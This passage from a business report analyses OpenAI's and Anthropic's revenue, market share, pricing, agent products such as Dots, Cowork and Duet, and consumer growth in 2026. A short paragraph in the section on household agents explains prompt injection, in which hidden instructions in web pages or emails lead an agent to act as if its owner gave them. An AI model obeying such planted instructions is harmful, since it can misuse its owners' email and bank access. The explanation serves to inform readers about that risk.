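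OpenAI's free users and business customers share the same scarce machines, so OpenAI can't sell businesses the computing time that free users take up. An aggregator in Thompson's strict sense would not have to ration its computing in this way. OpenAI still plans to increase its number of weekly users, according to a person familiar with its plans.

### What a free user costs and earns

OpenAI doesn't publish the inference cost of a free user, but reported figures are enough for a rough estimate. With 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million payers, about 8% pay, which leaves 1.1 billion free users, or eleven for each subscriber. Free use covers its cost when

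*a + p/11 ≥ c*

where *a* is the advertising revenue per free user per month, *p* is what an average subscriber's fee leaves after the cost of serving that subscriber, and *c* is the cost of serving a free user.

Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year, spread over 1.1 billion people, is $1.82 each, or about 15 cents a month. This is slightly too high because it attributes none of the revenue to Go subscribers, who also see ads. The cost of serving each person can be estimated from the number of messages they send. *How People Use ChatGPT* counted 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. That is 3.6 messages a day per user, or 107 a month.

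The cost per message is the least certain number. If the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 400 for a message, an API customer pays 2 cents at the prices used earlier, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At Anthropic's ratio of 15 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, serving that message costs 0.3 cents. OpenAI's ratio may differ, and its free users may get a cheaper model, so the table also shows a lower and a higher cost.

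| Computing cost per message | Cost per free user per month | Cost of all free users per year | Share that $2 billion of ads covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 11 cents | $1.4 billion | All of it |
| 0.3 cents | 32 cents | $4.2 billion | 47% |
| 1 cent | $1.07 | $14.1 billion | 14% |

In the middle case, advertising pays for about half the cost and leaves a gap of 17 cents per free user per month. Subscriptions would close the gap if OpenAI had about $1.90 a month left from each subscriber after covering the cost of that subscriber's own use. A $20 subscriber who mostly chats could easily leave that much, but one who runs agents all day might not.

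Advertising alone could also close the gap. At $15 to $40 per thousand views, OpenAI earns 1.5 to 4 cents per view, so earning 32 cents takes 8 to 21 views a month. That is one ad for every five to thirteen messages, which seems achievable, although users in poorer countries are worth less to advertisers and many conversations are too sensitive for ads. Ad revenue also has plenty of room to grow. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024 with about 3.3 billion daily users, or roughly $48 each, though people spend far longer scrolling through its feeds than using a chatbot.

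The estimate also suggests that free chat is not the main reason OpenAI loses money. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $44 billion a year at that pace. Free users would account for about a tenth of that annual loss in the middle case and a third in the most expensive case, before counting advertising revenue. Free use would matter more if people started asking for work that takes far more computing than a chat.

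### Dots

OpenAI's newest consumer product is work of that kind. Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the app. Once the user gives a Dot a standing assignment and connects it to accounts, it can browse the web, send email and make purchases. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that detects a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and one that finds a recently bought TV is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

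OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers to Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a small launch would show how people used it. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month Plus subscribers worldwide, at no extra charge.

In November Adam Fry, head of ChatGPT's consumer business, had said that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says it managed this by having Dots pass many tasks to models that are cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, its top model at the September launch. One of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries. A Dot can still use much more computing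 than a chat, and a fixed fee of $20 leaves OpenAI exposed to the costs of heavy users, as the subsidised coding plans do.

Dots, OpenAI's always-on AI agents, could make ChatGPT harder to leave. A user who switches assistants has to reconnect every account, repeat each standing instruction and decide whether to trust another company with their passwords. US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), and OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses. Making purchases for users, as well as advising on them, would be a first step toward a shopping business.

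It also creates a possible conflict of interest. A Dot is useful because it looks for the best deal for its owner, while advertisers pay to have their offers noticed. Plus and Pro have no ads, so Dots and ads are separate for now. But since September, OpenAI has been testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026).

Free users don't have Dots, so the product reaches at most the 100 million who pay. OpenAI has given no figures for how many of them use Dots or how much they delegate to it. Meta's Muse and the start-up Instinct sell similar assistants.

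### Too many products?

Critics think OpenAI has tried to turn its audience into too many businesses at once. Tariq Krim, a French technology writer, lists shopping, hardware, a cheap subscription, purchases inside ChatGPT, a social network for video, a browser, advertising and website publishing. In *Le jour où OpenAI et Anthropic ont divergé* (2026), he calls these products apparently disconnected and contrasts them with Anthropic's concentration on what earns it money. Yet spreading its effort has not made OpenAI slow to launch features. Krim also compared 44 features of the two companies' products, and OpenAI was still first with 14 of those introduced since 2025, against 12 for Anthropic.

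Some of the consumer products OpenAI has launched did not last. It opened Sora, a video network for making and sharing AI-generated clips, in September 2025 and decided to close it the following March. Generating video takes a lot of computing, and Sora's users brought in little money to pay for it. Some advertising specialists complain that OpenAI experimented with video and commerce before it concentrated on ads in ChatGPT.

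OpenAI's autumn sales strengthened the critics' case. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed from two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which some early testers disliked for coding. Advertising revenue roughly doubled between August and late November but was too small to raise the total much.

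OpenAI answers that it is an increasingly diversified business at a very early stage. A spokesperson said its business run rate doubled in the third quarter and pointed to advertising that is "scaling rapidly" and new markets in cybersecurity. The doubling came before the plateau, so it doesn't show that growth has resumed.

In his memo, Brockman partly accepts the criticism. He tells staff to consider the effect on revenue before taking on a project, and to plan most projects over about six months. He makes exceptions for long-term investments such as using AI to develop drugs, and for keeping OpenAI's general reasoning models at the frontier. He expects those models, which businesses also buy, to be the most important source of revenue growth over the next two years.

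## Who is winning business customers, and on what terms?

Businesses spend considerably more with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Anthropic's lead in the number of business customers is much smaller, and since the summer of 2026 OpenAI has used lower prices to win over some of Anthropic's largest accounts.

### The contest since 2025

At the end of 2023 OpenAI had half of the business market for language models sold through an API. By July 2025 its share was 25%, behind Anthropic's 32%, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a press release from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, based the estimate on a survey of more than 150 technical leaders, which Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) describe in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*.

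The payments company Ramp tracks how many US businesses pay each AI developer. About one business in 25 paid Anthropic in January 2025. The share reached 14.3% by October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and 19.5% by January 2026, according to its *Anthropic's breakout month*. Companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers that winter, often from GitHub Copilot or Cursor, as Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported in April that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, published a list of reasons to stay bearish on Anthropic alongside the result, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

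| Share of US businesses on Ramp that paid each company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The jump between April and July probably overstates the real increase. After the April figures, Ramp enlarged its sample from the 50,000 businesses that VentureBeat (2026) mentions to more than 70,000, and changed how it tracks purchases from each vendor, as Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. OpenAI's share had barely moved in a year and then rose by seven points, so Ramp seems to count more customers for both companies under the new method. Anthropic's lead was 2.1 points in April and 4.2 in October.

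OpenAI's recovery began in July with its GPT-5.6 models, helped by a weak start for Anthropic's Fable 5. A month after its release, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses on Ramp bought from Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts Fable's price at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice Sol's. In August Kharazian blamed Fable's weak start on its price and data retention rule, and said OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers in the third quarter (TechCrunch, relayed in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

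Users of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September, for the first time since February 2024. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, warns that OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, that more than half of its traffic comes from outside the United States, and that large companies often buy through negotiated contracts or cloud providers instead.

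The recovery then faded. Among users of Ramp's tool for tracking token bills, OpenAI's share of token spending fell from 44.2% in the week ending 25 September to 35.1% four weeks later, while Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5% (Ramp, 2026). Comparing two single weeks may exaggerate the change, because over October as a whole spending on OpenAI grew by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic by 0.5%. But in November spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% while spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%, according to *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026). That fits the Wall Street Journal's account of flat revenue at OpenAI in the autumn.

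### What each measure counts

Ramp measures adoption from card payments and bills, counting a business as an Anthropic customer in any month in which it paid Anthropic. Its software identifies the purchase from the merchant's name and the lines on the receipt. Ramp (2025) argues that payments are a better guide than surveys, because managers may not know or agree on what counts as using AI. The method misses free accounts, subscriptions that employees buy for themselves, and large companies that manage their expenses through another provider. It may also miss Claude purchases billed by a cloud provider, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Ramp accepts the criticism that its customers are keener on AI than most businesses.

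Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now takes 55% of business spending on model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. The estimates are based on what buyers report. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US decision-makers for the study between 8 and 26 September 2026, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The shares leave out the chat assistant seats that businesses buy for their staff, which are probably a better market for OpenAI.

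Menlo profits if Anthropic looks strong, but a survey by a16z, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI ahead. It asked technology chiefs at large companies around the start of 2026 and found 78% using OpenAI's models in production and 44% using Anthropic's, with about 56% of the money going to OpenAI. The two firms asked different people about different kinds of spending, which could explain the conflicting results without either having distorted its figures. Large companies also favoured OpenAI in a March 2026 survey of about 500 respondents by Enterprise Technology Research, summarised in SaaStr (2026). In that survey, 56% used OpenAI and planned to continue, against 48% for Anthropic. OpenAI's lead on that measure had been 41 points a year earlier. The a16z and Enterprise Technology Research surveys both predate Anthropic's lead in Ramp's count, so large companies may since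 have shifted towards Anthropic too.

Revenue covers every customer, but it becomes public late. In August, Wheatley (2026) used OpenAI's published results to report that the company was losing ground, in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. A few days later, Kitson (2026) used Ramp's newer spending data to report the reverse, in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*.

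Neither company publishes an exact figure for business revenue. OpenAI's was a little over $5 billion in the third quarter, and counting cloud partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, might add $4 billion. Anthropic's would be about $13.6 billion if the analyst Rolfes was right that businesses supply roughly 80% of its total. On these figures, Anthropic sold businesses 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as OpenAI did. Menlo's shares imply 1.8 times, and Ramp's token data for late October imply 1.7. The sources have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is good evidence that businesses spend more with Anthropic.

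| Measure | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that paid anything (Ramp) | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Share of token spending in a sample of businesses (Ramp) | Week ending 23 October 2026 | 60.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of business API spending, estimated from a survey (Menlo) | September 2026 | 55% | 31% |
| Business revenue, partly estimated | Third quarter of 2026 | About $13.6 billion | $5 billion to $9 billion |

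Customer counts and revenue give different pictures of the market because a few customers spend most of the money. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two developers' business revenue. In October the median business that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the median business in the top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee, or roughly 625 times as much.

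If the heavy spender moved 90% of its work from Anthropic to OpenAI, it would still pay both companies, so Ramp's adoption figures would not change. But Anthropic would lose as much revenue as if more than 560 typical customers had left. Anthropic could also gain thousands of small customers in a month when its revenue from businesses falls.

### OpenAI turns to businesses and programmers

OpenAI released Codex in 2025, a few months after Anthropic released Claude Code. At a staff meeting in July 2026, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that Anthropic had started the year strongly and that OpenAI had to catch up in coding. He said the growth of Codex was encouraging, and that some heavy users of Claude Code were looking for alternatives after seeing their bills. 虎嗅's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (2026) reports the meeting, where Taylor and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, credited OpenAI's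 faster growth to the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for businesses.

OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in August, about double the figure at the end of 2025, according to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), citing Bloomberg. That month Friar announced that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, and in November Greg Brockman gave much the same explanation for the change as she and Taylor had given in July for OpenAI's growth, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

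Reports differ on how fast consumer revenue grew from June to July. 凤凰网 puts it at 20%. But according to 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that total revenue grew 20%. The internal memo that Bloomberg saw gives the same figure. If total revenue grew 20% and business revenue grew 32% to just over half of the total, consumer revenue grew about 10%. Business revenue would then have grown around three times as fast, a much wider difference than 凤凰网's figures suggest.

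OpenAI's sales organisation has been less stable than its sales. The company hired Denise Dresser, then chief executive of the workplace messaging service Slack, as its first chief revenue officer in December 2025. She left after about eight months, and Dali Rajic, formerly president of the security company Wiz, took over in August. OpenAI is also reorganising the sales unit so that the same people demonstrate products before a sale and support the customer afterwards.

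Codex has grown quickly but remains well behind Claude Code. Menlo estimates that businesses are spending on AI coding tools at a rate of $34 billion a year, 7.7 times as much as in 2025. Coding agents sold by model developers account for $24 billion of that, up from $1 billion. Claude Code and Codex together have about 70% of the market, and *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) describes Claude Code as far ahead, with a majority of all the spending. Codex could therefore have at most about 20% of the market, or about $7 billion a year.

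Programmers are worth this effort because their departments still do most of the buying. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, though the amount had fallen since early summer. Customer support grew from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models over the expensive ones that earn both companies the most, so a lead in that market may be worth less than a lead in coding.

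### Discounts and price cuts

Large customers of both companies often commit to spending millions of dollars a year. At Anthropic, this earns them around 15% off list prices, according to the technology newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic’s Hard Cap vs OpenAI’s Soft Touch*. Parekh draws on The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, for which managers at three software firms described their contracts.

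When a customer uses up its commitment early, Anthropic ends the discount at once, and the customer must either sign a new agreement or pay list prices. One manager said Anthropic's sales team starts calling and emailing the second a customer reaches the cap. OpenAI continues the discount through the end of the following calendar month while the two sides negotiate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically keep the discounted price for the whole term of a cloud contract.

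Losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, because a customer that was paying 85 cents now pays a dollar. A company that spends $1 million a month at Anthropic's discounted rate would pay about $1.18 million a month for the same tokens from the day it reached its cap. With OpenAI, a company that used up its commitment on 10 September would keep the old price until 31 October.

OpenAI has also cut its prices. It halved the price of new models for customers who reach them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, and in late September Sam Altman advertised its latest models as "half the price per token, and even less per task". Some large buyers negotiated more. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* names several that moved work, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity*, gives the details:

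- At Rippling, which makes HR software, Anthropic's models did 57% of the engineers' AI coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%. By October OpenAI had 52% and Anthropic 18%. Rippling's chief executive said OpenAI was cheaper.
- Replit, whose app lets people build software by describing it, moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI for a discount of more than 30% on a contract worth over $100 million a year. It had planned to stay with Anthropic, which refused to renew an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spend more.
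- CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as its main supplier within six months.
- A US bank doubled its ChatGPT seats to 500 while still paying about $40,000 a year, or less than $7 a seat per month. The usual price is $20 or more. The bank had begun moving some work to Claude.

OpenAI also offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off its models if it used Codex instead of Claude Code. The Information's examples show that some of the largest buyers will switch suppliers to save money, but not how many moved the other way, because The Information was looking for customers that OpenAI had won.

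Anthropic has cut prices too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that both companies announced a series of cuts over the summer, and that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. (Averages are far below list prices such as $5 mainly because agents reread the same text many times, and developers charge much less for text they have already processed.) Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, the average price fell 16% at Anthropic, from 73 to 61 cents, and 42% at OpenAI, from 80 to 46 cents.

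Cheaper tokens did not bring OpenAI more money from Ramp's customers over those four weeks. Based on Ramp's totals and market shares, these customers bought about 27% more tokens from OpenAI and paid it about 14% less, while they bought about 46% more from Anthropic and paid it about 28% more. These percentages are rough, since Ramp's price averages imply an even larger fall in OpenAI's revenue. Four weeks is too short to judge a strategy meant to win customers for years, and buyers had other reasons to prefer Anthropic's models that autumn.

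Anthropic can probably afford to charge less. It told at least one business partner that its gross margin on existing models was around 75%, so tokens sold for $100 cost it $25 to serve. After a 30% discount it would collect $70 and keep $45. But other large customers will ask for any discount it gives Replit, and Anthropic has been short of computing power for most of the year, so it may have been able to sell that capacity to someone else at full price. It also had reason to protect its margins before its November listing. OpenAI has projected computing costs well above its revenue for 2026, so its investors are in effect paying for its discounts.

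OpenAI is cheaper for companies buying tokens in bulk, but the advantage reverses on fixed monthly plans. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tested the usage limits of the main subscriptions and found that a $200 plan from Anthropic bought about five times as much use, valued at API prices, as one from OpenAI. A small firm whose programmers use personal-style plans could therefore find Anthropic cheaper.

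### How easily can a customer switch?

Companies whose products call a model through an API can switch fastest. Their engineers point the software at a different model, adjust the instructions it sends, and test whether the results are as good. Replit changed its code in a few hours and moved its products in a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic. Companies like Replit and Cursor that resell tokens inside their own apps keep whatever they save, so they have a strong reason to move. Cursor has moved business from Anthropic to OpenAI and to the Grok models of SpaceX, which bought Cursor in 2026.

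Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can move work between the two without a new contract. In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for some kind of AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, paid both. In January the minimum was 8.6% of businesses, or 18% of those that paid for AI. Ramp's change of method accounts for some of the increase, but OpenAI's share of businesses also rose over the period. Anthropic seems to have grown mostly by becoming a second supplier to companies that kept OpenAI.

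Contracts delay some customers from switching. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) put the average AI contract at $530,000 in 2025 and projected $1 million for 2026. But a commitment to spend a fixed sum binds a customer only until the sum is spent, and fast-growing customers spend it early. Anthropic's hard cap then raises their price just when they are free to leave. The cap protects Anthropic's margin on customers who have no good alternative, but it gave Replit a reason to take OpenAI's offer.

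Integration is a stronger tie once a company runs many agents. The company needs software to decide when each agent runs, what it may access and what happens if a step fails, and both developers sell tools for this. A company that builds on one developer's tools must rebuild those permissions and procedures if it leaves, which is far more work than changing the model name in its code. In an August survey by VentureBeat, 52 of the 75 companies that had OpenAI's agent tools used them as their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. Marshall stresses that the sample was self-selected and leaned towards mid-sized companies outside technology, and that the leading platform changed from one survey to the next. If the result holds, OpenAI's customers may be harder to win away than its share of spending suggests.

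Buyers seem aware of the risk. Of the 169 companies in the survey, 28% said their main concern about letting a model developer control their agents was inflexibility across models and tools, and another 16% named lock-in. A third expected to combine a developer's tools with outside software by the end of the year.

Anthropic's main protection is habit, because programmers have learned to work with Claude Code. Bratton reported in July that the tool was proving hard to displace even though customers' bills had surged. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, trains new engineers on Codex with free credits from OpenAI and from an investor that also backs OpenAI. It still expects to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year and less than $300,000 on Codex. But Rippling's engineers were used to Claude Code too, and Anthropic lost about two-thirds of its share of their AI coding work in about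 five months once Rippling set out to cut costs.

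## How can a maker of coding tools reach ordinary consumers?

Anthropic's most plausible way to reach consumers is to adapt the agent it built for programmers. Programmers would adopt the agent first, office workers would follow, and some of them would then use it at home for bills, bookings and shopping. Boris Cherny of Claude Code says Anthropic planned the move from programmers to a wider audience. The idea that people would then use the agent at home comes mainly from outside commentators, though several of Anthropic's 2026 products fit it.

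### From writing code to running errands

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and checks the results, and little of this is specific to programming. Suppose someone has a folder of 200 photographed receipts and needs an expense report. The agent can read each picture, write and run a short program that puts the dates and amounts into a spreadsheet, and compare the total with the receipts. The user never has to look at the program.

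An agent that also controls a web browser can use the same loop to fill in online forms. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an extension that clicks links, types text and fills in forms, using the accounts the user has already logged in to. Buying something online means filling in a form that asks for a card number, so the agent needs little extra skill to shop, but the user has to trust it much more.

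The product has to change a good deal as it moves from one group of users to the next.

| | Programmer | Office worker | The same person at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Typed commands in a text window | Desktop app that works on a chosen folder | Phone app that sends messages |
| Price | Up to about $1,500 a month for heavy users, paid by the employer | Less than $75 a month on average, paid by the employer | $20 a month or nothing, paid by the user |
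| Permissions | A project's code and test programs | Work files, email and calendars, under an IT department's rules | Bank, shopping and private email accounts, with nobody supervising |
| Errors | Tests catch many, and earlier versions are easy to restore | A colleague may notice | A wrong booking or payment may be hard to reverse |

Permissions are probably the hardest part to redesign. A programmer who sees an agent ask to run a command can usually judge whether it is safe. Most other people can't, and they will start approving everything if the agent asks too often. But an agent that rarely asks can do more damage before anyone notices.

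Prompt injection makes this worse. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them as if they came from its owner. A household agent that handles email is more exposed than a coding agent that works only on a company's own files, because much more of what it reads comes from strangers, and it may also have access to a bank account.

### How Cowork came about

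Customers were using Claude Code for more than programming before Anthropic had a product for those uses. People with no programming background used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants, according to Nolan's interview with Cherny. But the name and the text window put off other non-programmers, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*.

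Anthropic's answer was Cowork, which it described as "Claude Code for the rest of your work". Cowork can read, edit and create files in a folder that the user gives it access to. Anthropic's demonstrations included tidying a downloads folder, turning screenshots of receipts into an expense spreadsheet and drafting a report from scattered notes. Cherny's team built Cowork quickly, which suggests that the agent itself needed little change and that most of the work went into the interface and the safeguards.

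Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the first version to 12 January 2026. It ran only on Macs and was limited to subscribers to Max, which costs $100 or $200 a month. Four days later Anthropic opened it to subscribers to Claude Pro, which costs $20 a month. (OpenAI's Pro plan starts at $100.) The general release for Mac and Windows followed on 9 April.

Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated inside the user's own, so a mistake is less likely to affect the rest of the user's computer. Anthropic added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed files. When it launched Cowork, Anthropic warned that the agent was still vulnerable to prompt injection and advised users to limit it to websites they trust.

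Public evidence about how people use Cowork is mostly anecdotal. Cherny has it message colleagues who haven't updated a shared spreadsheet. He had also heard of a researcher who used it to search museum archives for basketry collections. In Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, an employee of Ramp recalls starting a client dashboard on a laptop and continuing on a phone while waiting for luggage. Anthropic's staff chose these examples, and all of them involve work. Enterprise users without Claude Code have a low average bill, which suggests that most office workers don't yet give Claude long tasks, although that average covers ordinary chat as well.

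### Consumer releases since January

Anthropic has since moved Cowork onto phones, combined it with the chat assistant and added products for personal life.

| Date (2026) | Release | First available to |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Analysis of health and fitness data from phones | Pro and Max, US only |
| 2 March | Memory of past chats | Free users, after paying ones |
| 7 July | Cowork on the web and on phones | Max, with other plans to follow |
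| 9 July | Monthly recap of use and optional break reminders | Free, Pro and Max |
| 14 July | Premium features at no charge | US school teachers |
| 16 September | Cowork and chat combined | Pro and Max |
| 16 September | Claude Docs and Slides, for documents and presentations | All plans, including Free |
| 21 October | Duet, a personal agent | Pro and Max, US waiting list |
| 5 November | Personal Finance | Pro, Max and Ultra, US only |

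The combination of Cowork and chat matters most for spreading Claude from the office to the home. Heath (2026), in *Anthropic gets closer to an AI super app*, thinks the leading developers all want one app with the power of a coding agent and the simplicity of a chatbot. Users of the combined Claude don't have to know which kind of tool a task needs. Cowork and chat have also shared a memory since August. In an example from The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, someone who mentions in one conversation that a deadline has moved to September doesn't have to repeat it in the next.

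Duet, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Dots, is a separate phone app that sends a briefing each morning, watches the user's connected accounts during the day and sends a message when something needs a decision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) says the agent asks before acting and never directly sees passwords. A separate model checks its messages for leaks of sensitive information. A household agent would raise the same permission problems, but Anthropic says it built Duet for professionals and small-business owners, and its examples include unpaid invoices, payroll and sales forecasts.

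Personal Finance is closer to a household product. It shows balances, upcoming bills and unusual charges from up to two years of transactions. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already had similar features (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). Users don't have to give Claude their banking passwords, and its connection to their bank is read-only, so it can give them a wrong answer but can't move or invest their money. That is a sensible way to start when nobody checks the agent's work.

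Anthropic has mostly given free users better chat and document tools, and kept its agents for subscribers. People can therefore use Claude without paying, but they can't easily discover what makes it different.

### The surge of February and March

Publicity contributed at least as much as new products to Claude's rise among consumers in early 2026. On 8 February, the day before ads first appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking AI assistants with ads, and promised to keep Claude ad-free. Sam Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had said it would keep ads separate from answers. Claude rose from 41st to 7th place in Apple's US app store, and its US downloads increased by 32%, according to Battelle's *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?* (2026).

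The dispute with the Pentagon peaked at the end of the month. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its sales to military contractors. By 3 March Claude was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States and among the top five on Google's store.

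Anthropic moved quickly to keep the newcomers. On 2 March it gave free users memory and released a tool that imports what a rival assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, has stored about a person, which makes switching easier. Business revenue did not slow, although Battelle had thought the dispute might turn Anthropic into a consumer company, with business revenue slowing "dramatically" while consumer revenue took off. Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, and subscriptions, including those that companies bought for their staff, supplied only 21% of revenue over the first nine months of the year.

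A place at the top of the download chart shows how many people tried Claude in a given week, but it is harder to find out how many kept using it. The best outside data come from Similarweb, a company that estimates the use of websites and apps. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 million and 969 million from May to August. The website therefore kept the audience it gained in the spring, but its monthly visits stopped growing.

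The total number of users can stay steady even when many people leave, if newcomers replace them. Similarweb found that 45% of new users were still active six months later, up from 25% before. Its data end in August, so the 45% figure covers only people who joined by about the end of February. They may include many who came after the Super Bowl but hardly any who came at the height of the Pentagon dispute. If people who joined during the dispute stayed at the same rate, a little under half of them would still have been using Claude in September. But people who download an app to support one side of a political argument may well lose interest sooner.

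The causes of the growth are also hard to separate. Cowork came out in January, Claude Code was drawing wide attention, and businesses were buying seats for staff who use the same website as consumers. Similarweb can't distinguish an employee preparing a presentation from a student asking about homework.

### How far behind is Claude?

The fairest comparison of the three main assistants uses figures from one source and one date. When Anthropic filed its draft registration in June, MediaPost reported EMARKETER's forecast and quoted EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott as saying that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". PPC Land reports Similarweb's figures for visits to AI websites worldwide, measured a few days earlier.

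| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US internet users expected to use it in 2026 (EMARKETER, June) | 5.4% | 36.6% | 27.4% |
| Share of visits to AI websites worldwide (Similarweb, 26 May) | 8.9% | 52.7% | 27.3% |

ChatGPT is nearly seven times as large as Claude by EMARKETER's forecast and about six times as large by Similarweb's traffic figures. The two measures count different things, so their rough agreement is reassuring. Similarweb leaves out the Gemini features inside Google's search engine and office software, and it may overstate Claude's share of traffic. It reports that share rising from 6.0% to 8.9% in a single month, while its count of visits to Claude grew by less than a fifth between April and May.

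In August, the latest month with detailed figures, Claude's website had 111 million visitors, up from 16.8 million a year earlier, and its phone apps had 157 million monthly users, up from 9.1 million. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added. The average visitor came 8.6 times for six minutes each, or about 52 minutes over the month. ChatGPT's average visitor came 11.9 times for 6.7 minutes each, or about 80 minutes. According to Rijo, Similarweb explains the difference by saying that most ChatGPT users have had the product for years, while most Claude users started in 2026.

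Anthropic spent very little to attract this audience, since only 0.46% of the website's traffic came from paid links. The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* (2026), citing the S-1, reports that about 40 million customers spent less than $100,000 each in the year to September and supplied 26% of revenue. That is about $9.2 billion, or $230 per customer, close to the price of a year on the $20 plan. The group includes small firms and programmers who pay by the token, and nobody outside the company can say how many of the 40 million are households. OpenAI says it has more than 100 million paying users.

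### The precedent of the personal computer

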